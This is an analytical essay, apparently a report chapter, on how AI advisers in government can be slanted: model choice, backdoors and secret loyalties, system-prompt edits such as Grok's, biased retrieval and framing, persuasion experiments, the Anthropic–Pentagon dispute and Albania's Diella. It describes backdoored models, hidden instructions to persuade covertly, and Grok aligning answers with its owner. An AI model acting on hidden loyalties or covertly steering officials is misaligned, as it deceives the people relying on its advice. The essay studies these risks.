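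A developer can also change a ministry's AI adviser by replacing its underlying model, without anyone in the ministry making a decision. Caputo proposes that some model updates should count legally as amendments to the rule the system applies, so the agency would have to follow a formal process before adopting them.

### Hidden objectives

Somebody may also tamper with a model on purpose and conceal it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), distinguish between sabotage, which makes a model less capable, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They describe three kinds of subversion:

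- **Systematic ideological bias** is a consistent political lean in a model's answers. The transport ministry's adviser might describe private contractors more warmly than public ones in every memo.
- **A basic backdoor** is harmful behaviour that appears only when the model meets a particular trigger. The adviser might assess all bids fairly until one particular company submits one.
- **A sophisticated secret loyalty** is a disposition to advance somebody's interests across many situations, with no trigger, while hiding the fact. The adviser might look for ways to help that company whether the question concerned road repairs, safety rules or next year's budget.

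Banerjee and Aarne consider ideological bias the least worrying of the three, since standard tests can reveal it fairly easily. They are probably right about a broad slant, such as support for a foreign ruling party. But standard tests would miss a slight preference for one road contractor, because they don't cover road contractors. To detect it, someone has to write tests for the decisions the ministry actually makes.

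Backdoors are already feasible. Banerjee and Aarne describe a security researcher who planted one in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. It let users get round the model's safety rules, a much more limited effect than steering a cabinet's decisions. They judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness and independence to act on a sophisticated secret loyalty, but might gain them in the near future. That judgement isn't a lasting reassurance for a ministry, which will keep buying newer models.

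The report is mainly about attackers such as foreign states, insiders and terrorists. In elite capture, the people with the strongest motive may already have legitimate control over the model, so they would not need to break in. They also have simpler methods than giving it a hidden objective.

### The system prompt

Anyone with permission to edit the system prompt can change an adviser's priorities in a few minutes. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody at xAI edited Grok's. The chatbot began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated things, such as a baseball player or a photograph of a dog. Musk had repeatedly promoted the same claim. The next day Grok also cast doubt on the accepted number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested that this was an accidental result of the same edit, since Grok had reportedly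 been told to distrust "mainstream narratives".

xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that broke its internal policies. It said that somebody had got round its review process, but did not say who, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) pointed out. The company restored the earlier prompt, and promised to publish its prompts, tighten its reviews and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Whether Musk knew of the change is not publicly established. For a designer of safeguards, the more useful fact is that the company had a review process and one person's change could still reach the public.

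Users spotted the change quickly because the answers were absurd. A more careful person would write something that sounded prudent. They might add a line to the system prompt of the transport ministry's adviser, telling it to give extra weight to contractors with experience of similar projects. Many officials would approve of that line, but it would favour the company that already maintains most of the roads. Only somebody who compared the old prompt with the new one, and knew which companies were bidding, would be likely to object.

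### Retrieved documents

Whoever approves an AI adviser's sources can influence its recommendations without changing the model or its instructions. A transport ministry's document library might include five studies paid for by road contractors but leave out the national auditor's critical report. The resulting memo could quote its sources accurately and still be biased toward the contractors. The auditor is most likely to notice the omission, if the ministry lets outsiders see the list of sources.

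Many more people can influence an adviser that searches the web. In July 2025 users discovered that Grok 4, xAI's new model, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025). Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The record of its intermediate steps showed that Grok searched X, Musk's social network, for Musk's posts on the subject, and it answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine".

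Willison found nothing in the system prompt about consulting Musk, and the prompt included an instruction to look for sources that represented all sides. His best guess was that the model had information about who built it and who owned the company, and that its reasoning led from there to Musk's posts. He thought xAI probably hadn't intended this. A few days later xAI gave much the same explanation, saying that when a user asked for Grok's opinion, the model reasoned that it had none and searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI added an instruction to the prompt for Grok to reach its own conclusions. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI also said it was working on a fix to the underlying model, which suggests that it did not expect the new instruction to be enough.

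If xAI's account is correct, Grok's answers followed the views of its owner, Musk, although nobody had arranged it. That would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, which requires intent. But an official who relied on those answers would still have received Musk's opinion instead of an independent one.

Strangers also influenced Grok's answers. When users asked for its surname, Grok searched the web and picked up a viral joke in which it had called itself "MechaHitler", according to xAI's statement as quoted by Willison (2025). A lobby group that wanted to influence a ministry's AI adviser might only need to publish material that the adviser's searches would find.

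### The wording of the question

An analyst can easily tilt the answer by rewording the question, and nobody will notice unless they see the question too. Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", as another user had suggested. Grok ran five searches and produced a long reply with a table of arguments from each side, although the prompt asked for a one-word answer. This was one trial with a model whose answers vary from run to run, so it doesn't measure how much wording matters in general.

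Honest questions can also be slanted. If an analyst at the transport ministry asks how private maintenance could save money, the adviser will list possible savings. If the analyst instead asks which arrangement would cost less over twenty years, including the cost of supervising the contractor, the adviser also has to consider the drawbacks. An analyst who asks the first question may be repeating it as the minister put it.

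### What reaches the decision-maker

A policy director, a private secretary or perhaps another AI system still has to decide which parts of the advice the minister reads. Cutting a four-page answer to a paragraph is ordinary office work, and whoever does it can drop a warning without writing anything false. The analyst who saw the full answer might notice the omission, but probably reports to the person who shortened it. Because a model's answers vary, an official can also ask the same question several times and forward the reply that suits them best.

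Tools such as Consult move part of this selection to an earlier stage, when they sort public comments into themes. Someone who objected might notice that the themes left out their objection, as long as the government publishes both the themes and the comments.

### Pressure from governments

Governments also put pressure on developers by setting conditions on what they buy and threatening to stop buying. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that allows agencies to buy only language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires accuracy, objectivity and openness about uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. An agency that ends a contract because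 a developer broke these rules can make the developer pay for removing the system.

There is a good case for such a rule, because taxpayers shouldn't have to fund a hidden political slant and a neutrality clause would give an agency grounds to act against a prompt change like Grok's. But the government that buys the model also judges whether it is neutral, and the order's example of an ideology to avoid is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", which that government opposes. A developer that stands to lose a large contract has a reason to find out what officials consider neutral and train its model to match. This risk would be smaller if an independent body, rather than officials who serve the president, tested models for slants in every direction.

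Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, shows how hard a government can press an AI supplier to change its terms. The department used Claude on terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept and threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused, which would allow the department to shut it out of sensitive systems. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and several cut off access within days.

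The government argues that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide which lawful operations the armed forces carry out, without a supplier's veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the department's risk memo, added that Anthropic could alter Claude's weights and safeguards, and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation. In a statement from the America First Policy Institute, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for the people who depend on its product.

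Anthropic replied that it had stated its limits openly, that they concerned uses for which it did not consider Claude safe, and that it had offered to help the department switch suppliers. On 27 August 2026 the district court in California ruled largely in its favour, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. Nobody disputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it, or that the department and its cloud providers tested each new model before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

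A federal appeals court in Washington took a different view on 25 September, when it upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. The California case depended on a law about sabotage and subversion by an "adversary". The appeals court applied a broader law from 2018, which it read as covering manipulation by "any person", whatever the motive. It accepted that Anthropic probably had "noble intentions". The company argued that it had no remote off switch, but the majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions for ever. The court also rejected the retaliation claim, holding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

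Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deception and subversion but not a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, criticised the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for widening the range of conduct that can count as a supply-chain risk.

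Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The designation remains in force in the meantime.

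The two courts' accounts of the technology are compatible. An installed model stays as it is, and the developer decides what the next one will be like. The appeals court was right that this gives a developer lasting influence, but every company that trains models for the government has that influence, so it cannot explain why the department excluded only Anthropic. The refused contract term does explain the exclusion, and it concerns who controls the use of Claude more than whether Claude's answers can be trusted.

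At the February meeting, Hegseth also told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. The California court accepted that the department may choose whichever vendor it likes. That freedom would also let officials choose a model because of the advice it gives. There is no public evidence that a developer has changed its model's advice to avoid being treated as Anthropic was, but any developer with large government contracts now has a motive to do so.

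### Advice as political cover

Some politicians may want an AI adviser mainly so they can blame it for an unpopular choice. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders come close to this argument in Schneier on Security's *AI in Government*. They discuss a tool that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, planned to use to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. In their view, such a system can't be an objective analyst because it is "an agent of human proponents with a partisan agenda". They add that for months it was unclear who ran the department or answered for its actions.

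If officials decide in advance to remove half the rules, the software can influence only which half. A minister could still present the result as neutral analysis, and anyone who objected to losing a particular rule would have to dispute the software's reasoning before they could challenge the political decision to cut half the rules.

Ministers used consultants and expert committees for the same purpose long before chatbots. Schneier and Sanders do not measure whether voters accept the excuse. An AI adviser can also make hiding harder, because if the system keeps a full record, that record will later count against a minister who ignored its warning. That gives a minister who wants cover a reason to control which answers the office keeps. Schneier and Sanders think other governments could use the technology well, such as to translate public services or speed up disability claims, if they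 disclosed each use and independent inspectors enforced the rules.

### A map for an imagined ministry

The transport ministry must decide whether to hand road maintenance to a private company. The ministry has bought a commercial AI model, and a contractor has adapted it to the ministry's work.

| Entry point | Who controls it | Cost of a tilt | Who might notice | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
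| Choice of model | Sponsor, with the purchasing office | A few trial questions | Losing suppliers, purchasing staff who saw the trials | The sponsor tries five models and buys the one that prefers private maintenance |
| Training and fine-tuning | Developer, then contractor | Very high for training, moderate for fine-tuning | Outside testers | The contractor fine-tunes the model on past awards, most of which went to one company |
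| System prompt | Head of the digital office | Minutes of work | Anyone who compares versions | A new line gives extra weight to experience |
| Retrieved documents | Policy director | A few hours of staff time | The national auditor | The library leaves out the auditor's critical report |
| Wording of the question | Analyst, who reports to the policy director | Nothing | Anyone who sees the question | The analyst asks only about savings |
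| Selection for the minister | Policy director | Nothing | The analyst | The summary drops a warning about supervision costs |

The policy director controls the last three rows, two of them directly and one through the analyst. She could steer the minister towards a private company without changing the model, and no test of the model would reveal it. If she hopes to work for a road contractor, she is a greater risk to the ministry than the developer is.

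## How far slanted advice moves decisions

The policy director in the imaginary transport ministry gains from tilting the advice only if it changes the minister's decision. Researchers have tested how far slanted AI advice changes people's views and choices, mostly by paying members of the public to write, shop, argue or set a budget with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to favour one side. The effects range from barely detectable to very large. Much depends on whether people had gone to the chatbot for help with the question it was slanted on.

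### Writing assistants with a built-in opinion

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment that later work builds on, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The rest used a writing assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that offered to continue their sentences. Hidden instructions made its suggestions either favorable or unfavorable to social media.

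People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to defend social media in their posts as people who wrote alone, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Participants' own opinions also shifted. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. This was a shift of 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). Only 10% of participants who already agreed with the suggestions, and 30% of those who disagreed, thought the suggestions were unbalanced.

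The two assistants moved people in opposite directions, which only the slant can explain. The comparison with people who wrote alone is weaker evidence, because having any assistant might change what someone writes. Good arguments probably weren't the main cause of the shift, since the posts already differed in their first sentences and the gap did not grow as people saw more suggestions. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may partly infer their opinions from what they have just written. If so, an analyst who drafts a memo with a slanted assistant may come to believe what the memo says.

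A Cornell University team that included Mor Naaman, one of the original researchers, followed this up in 2026 with two experiments on 2,582 people. Participants' views again moved towards the assistant's position, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* The topics included the death penalty and voting by felons, on which many people already have firm views. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reported a shift of roughly half a point on a five-point scale, even when people did not accept the suggested text, and no meaningful difference from warnings about bias.

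### Budgets, policies and purchases

Dividing a city's budget is closer to government work than writing a social media post. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, to act as a mayor dividing money among public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. Participants submitted a budget to a chatbot, discussed it, and then made a final one. Hidden instructions made some of the chatbots liberal and others conservative.

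Democrats who talked to a conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to a liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. Participants sent only about five messages on average, and nearly half asked the chatbot for its opinion on the budget, as an official might.

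In a separate task on obscure policies, even the neutral chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans towards the liberal side on topics that liberals tend to support. A ministry could therefore still receive slanted advice after removing every hidden instruction from its AI adviser.

About 54% of the people with a biased chatbot recognised the bias. It seemed to influence them as much as it did the others, although the sample was too small to rule out that recognising the bias gave some protection. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with 2,144 Americans, in which ChatGPT was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. A minister's suspicion may therefore help, but warnings failed in the Cornell experiments, which is a reason not to depend on it.

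Checking facts may not help much either, because accurate advice can still be slanted. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 people discuss American defence spending with one of three chatbots. All three gave the same accurate budget information, but one framed it to favour cuts, one framed it to favour increases, and one was neutral. Compared with people who used the neutral chatbot, those who used the other two shifted their preferences in the direction of the framing.

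About a third of the conservatives who talked to the chatbot that favoured cuts, and more than half of the liberals who talked to the one that favoured increases, resisted and held their original position more firmly. Wise and colleagues call the study exploratory, and 178 of the 514 people they recruited did not complete it. If the pattern is real, slanted advice works best on offices that already lean the same way.

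An experiment on shopping may be a better guide than one on politics to the influence of an AI adviser that recommends suppliers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book to keep. They secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so about 20% of people would have picked a sponsored book by chance.

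| How participants chose a book | Share who picked a sponsored one |
|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, in neutral language | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide the fact | 40.7% |

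Concealment cut the sponsor's gain over chance by about half, but fewer than 15% of people who used the concealing chatbot reported any bias. The labels and the warning made no statistically significant difference to what people chose.

These effects are much larger than those in the political experiments, probably because few people care which of several novels they read. A ministry choosing a road contractor has published criteria, several officials who must agree, and losing bidders who may complain. The result is most worrying for small purchases, where one person asks for a recommendation and takes it.

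### Persuasion on request and in passing

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with competitive debaters and professional canvassers in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four experiments, run mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions, and 5.9 points further than the canvassers.

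In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, a conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI's replies averaged 294 words, and each conversation contained about 37 checkable claims. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than debaters they had coached. False claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could rarely tell them apart. A minister who reads a one-paragraph summary sees few of these claims, so a long answer probably mainly persuades the staff who read it in full.

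Some models are more persuasive than others. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive. Switching to a new underlying model could therefore make slanted advice more persuasive even if nobody edits the system prompt.

People may also resist a machine's arguments less than a person's. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they came from a person. Those who believed they were talking to AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in convincing software. If ministers react the same way, they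 may raise fewer objections to an AI adviser's recommendation than to a colleague's.

All these people had agreed to discuss a set subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people who hadn't. They built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 registered American voters used for four weeks to get familiar with it. For the next eight weeks, some participants' chatbots had hidden instructions to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their mind about basic income.

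Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. These shifts were equivalent to changes of 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a $1,500 monthly payment. The 1-point shift is small enough to be due to chance.

Velez and colleagues found that the chatbot seldom had a chance to raise basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. The argument also had little effect when it did appear, with an estimated shift of only 0.068 standard deviations among people who received it because of the hidden instructions. A passing mention contained far fewer words about basic income than the open conversation did.

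This is good evidence against the fear that a company could quietly steer a whole electorate by editing a system prompt. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no sign that AI is as persuasive outside experiments as it is in them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that AI's persuasive power may be hard to turn into influence. But the main obstacle Velez and colleagues found hardly exists in a government office. The transport ministry's analyst asks about road maintenance because the minister has to decide on it, so a slant on road maintenance can affect every answer.

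A side test in the same study is closer to the analyst's situation. Velez and colleagues paid 2,922 participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight weeks of covert argument, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. For an official who asks an AI adviser about the subject on which it is slanted, this test is probably a better guide than either the 1-point or the 21-point result.

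How long an effect lasts also matters less in government than in an election. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. With that decline, a campaign that started a year before polling day would lose most of its effect by the vote, but a contract that a minister signed on the afternoon of the briefing would already be in place.

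Participants whose chatbot argued covertly rated it slightly more biased than other participants rated theirs, and were less inclined to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that manipulates its users risks losing them. That risk gives ordinary users some protection, but an official whose ministry has installed a single AI adviser can't switch to another.

### What officials do with algorithmic advice

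Civil servants have experience, colleagues and rules that a paid volunteer lacks. Researchers who study them have mostly looked for automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments with 605 to 1,345 participants each. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Participants deferred no more to the algorithm than to the expert.

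In the second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found a different problem, which they call selective adherence. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The effect was equally strong whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. Participants seem to have used the advice to justify a judgement they were already inclined to make.

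The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence either. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the scandal's effect from the effects of other differences between civil servants and the earlier participants. It also doesn't show whether such alertness lasts, or extends to a slant unrelated to ethnicity.

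These results are encouraging, but they concern a simple prediction that participants could compare with other evidence. A language model supplies reasons along with its recommendation, and often the evidence too. Resistance to obvious errors also doesn't rule out a gradual effect. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot asked people whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy, then showed them a biased AI system's answer. Participants changed their answer in about a third of the cases where the system disagreed with them, and their own judgements became more biased as a result. An official may make similar judgements with the same AI adviser every week.

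The largest gap in the evidence is that none of the experiments described here tested ministers, board members or heads of agencies on decisions they really had to make. In Fisher's experiment, members of the public played mayors with imaginary money, and in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's, civil servants judged a hypothetical teacher. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, still says only that automation bias may be a problem among civil servants who design policy with AI, and that it needs research.

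The existing results do not show whether ministers would be easier or harder to sway. Ministers often know their subject, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among better-informed people, at 5.4 points against 7.0. They also have staff who can contradict the adviser. But ministers are short of time, and in Jakesch and colleagues' study the AI assistant most influenced the writing of the participants who finished fastest.

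Governments also make it hard to find out how far chatbots influence their decisions. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (Marsh, 2026), a report for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, describes a request for the chatbot prompts of Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister. His ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister. Yet Wildberger had told a newspaper that he often spent one or two hours a day using them, particularly Claude, to structure his thoughts.

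### A small slant in many offices

An adviser that changes very few decisions can still be valuable to whoever controls it, if enough offices use it. Suppose 400 local road offices each face one close decision between a private contractor and a public workforce, and slanted advice flips eight of these decisions (2%). If each office has its own adviser with its own slant, some flips will favor the contractors and others the public workforce, leaving a typical imbalance of about three decisions (the square root of eight) in an unpredictable direction. If all 400 offices use a system with the same slant, all eight decisions go the same way.

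| Offices | Share of decisions flipped | Decisions flipped | Typical imbalance if slants are independent | Imbalance if the slant is shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2% | 8 | About 3, either way | 8, one way |
| 400 | 10% | 40 | About 6, either way | 40, one way |
| 40,000 | 2% | 800 | About 28, either way | 800, one way |

A shared slant that flips 2% of decisions therefore does more for one side than independent slants five times as strong. The difference also grows with scale, because a hundred times as many offices multiplies the shared imbalance by a hundred and the independent one by only ten. Eight towns made the wrong choice in either case, so independent slants still harm the towns they mislead even when the effects cancel out overall. But only a shared slant reliably benefits someone, which gives them a reason to arrange it.

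The experiments suggest that 2% is a conservative estimate for close decisions. If opinion is evenly split and follows a bell curve, the 0.168 shift from the social media test would raise support from 50% to about 57%, and the 0.034 shift from covert argument would raise it to just over 51%. This conversion is rough, and it applies results from paid volunteers to officials, who may be harder to persuade.

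The slant would also be very hard to see in the results. With no slant, about 200 of the 400 offices would choose the contractor, and chance would often move that number by ten, so an auditor who found 208 would have no reason to suspect a slant. Across 40,000 offices, chance would usually move the number by about 100. An extra 800 would stand out, but only if somebody collected all the decisions in one place.

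### The same few models

Computer scientists call many institutions' reliance on one system "algorithmic monoculture". Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raised the worry that a biased model with enough users could shift a whole population's position on a policy. In government, AlgorithmWatch warns, officials' apparent agreement may come from their chatbots if they all ask similar questions. A minister would normally give more weight to a view shared by three departments, even though all three might have got it from one model.

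Governments use more than one AI supplier. In Britain, more than 6,000 officials used Redbox, an in-house tool built on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, before the government began to wind it down in 2025. The Cabinet Office turned to Google's Gemini, the Ministry of Justice bought ChatGPT for 2,500 civil servants, and many departments got Microsoft's Copilot. This is more variety than in the example of 400 offices, but there are fewer distinct models than products because several companies resell the same ones.

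Different models can also give the same answer. After the Trump administration announced its tariffs in April 2025, observers found a formula that reproduced the figures, and several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to solve trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch concedes that nobody can prove the administration got it from a chatbot. If it did, a second opinion from another company's model might only have confirmed the first. Instructions to slant advice also seem to work across models. Salvi and colleagues gave five models from different companies the same instructions to promote sponsored books, and the instructions worked about equally well on all of them.

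Language models tend to adapt their answers to what they can infer about the user's preferences, which researchers call sycophancy. When AlgorithmWatch asked models which policy the evidence most strongly supported, changing only the politician who would receive the answer, from a Social Democrat to a Christian Democrat, sometimes reversed it. Offices under different parties might therefore get different slants from the same model instead of a shared one. Advice across government would then be less lopsided, but each minister would hear more of what they already believed, and people in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's second experiment were readiest to follow advice that matched their beliefs.

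Human advisers are biased too, so a fair comparison has to include their bias. AlgorithmWatch accepts that bias and hidden influence were risks in government long before chatbots. Human advisers' biases aren't independent either, because senior officials often attend the same universities, hire the same consultants and listen to the same lobbyists. If the human advisers in the 400 road offices already favoured contractors enough to flip 3% of decisions, replacing them with a shared AI adviser that flipped 2% would reduce the imbalance from twelve decisions to eight. Rejecting the AI adviser solely because it is biased would then mean keeping the more biased human advisers.

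Getting 400 human advisers to favour one company takes years of hiring, training and lobbying, and some of them will refuse or talk to a journalist. If AI advisers share a system prompt, one person with access to it could slant them all in an evening. Correcting the prompt would be just as quick, but somebody would first have to notice the slant.

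## The sponsor's duties, powers and penalties

Unlike the UAE and Kazakhstan, Albania has a legal text that names the person responsible for its best-known AI system, Diella, which the government calls a minister. That person is the prime minister, Edi Rama. Naming him does not settle what he must do, who can question him or what happens if he fails.

### Albania's virtual minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot built by the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which also runs e-Albania, the platform citizens use for public services. In September 2025 Rama presented Diella as a cabinet member that would oversee all public procurement and make tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025).

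In mid-December AKSHI's director and deputy director were placed under house arrest. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reported that anti-corruption prosecutors suspected both of belonging to a criminal group that manipulated the agency's tenders. The investigation covers 19 procurements together worth up to about €59 million. Prosecutors allege that the group chose winners in advance, inflated prices and threatened competitors, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026).

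No court has tested these allegations at trial. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that prosecutors had charged the two officials but not indicted them, and that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. By October a former head of the intelligence service had also been placed under house arrest in the case, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!* The High Court has since replaced the former AKSHI director's house arrest with a travel ban and a duty to report twice a month. She was still under investigation on 17 November, according to Top Channel's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSH-it sërish në SPAK* (2026).

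Rama had promised that Diella would be immune to bribes and intimidation. Prosecutors now suspect the heads of the agency that built it of taking part in a scheme that used both, though none of this is evidence that anyone slanted Diella.

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the passages on Diella in the two presidential decrees that appointed Rama and his ministers. On 8 October 2026 a majority of the judges rejected the request because none of the court's powers covered the case. Veritas' *Diella qëndron në qeveri. Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD* (2026) reproduces the reasoning. The court can review decrees that lay down general rules, but these passages could affect only the prime minister. It can settle disputes between branches of government, but the members were neither a party to such a dispute nor directly harmed by one.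 It can also examine whether a person is eligible for a constitutional post, but it found no office-holder to examine, regardless of how the decrees described Diella.

The judges did state a principle that courts elsewhere could borrow. As Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) summarised it, using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, responsibilities or accountability. The full judgment followed on 9 November. According to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën* (2026), it treats the creation of the platform as within the prime minister's powers, and Diella as having no legal personality and exercising no public functions. Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026) adds that the decrees created no new ministry.

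That description may not fit for long. The day after the judgment came out, Rama told a forum in Paris that he was aiming for public procurement done entirely with AI, according to 24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje* (2026). A week later he presented a new purchasing system in which Diella would supervise drafting technical specifications, calculating price ceilings and evaluating bids. *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, from the government's Media and Information Agency, reports his assurance that decisions will remain human. Rama also promised a second avatar, Gjoni, to handle parts of the process, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni*. When an official signs off a ranking under Diella's supervision, the decision is legally a human one, even though whoever controls Diella's settings may have made most of it.

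### Who should hold the post

Albania chose a single sponsor, a politician who heads the body that takes the advice. Another government could choose differently on each of these three points.

The case for naming a single person is that outsiders then know whom to ask. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, go further and argue that a specific person should answer for each decision to which a language model contributed. CRAFT stands for control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Under the accountability principle, the named person cannot pass responsibility to the model and must answer for which sources it used and for the final wording. The three applied this principle to their own paper by disclosing that a language model had helped to gather material, drafted the summary table and helped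 with editing, and by taking responsibility for the result.

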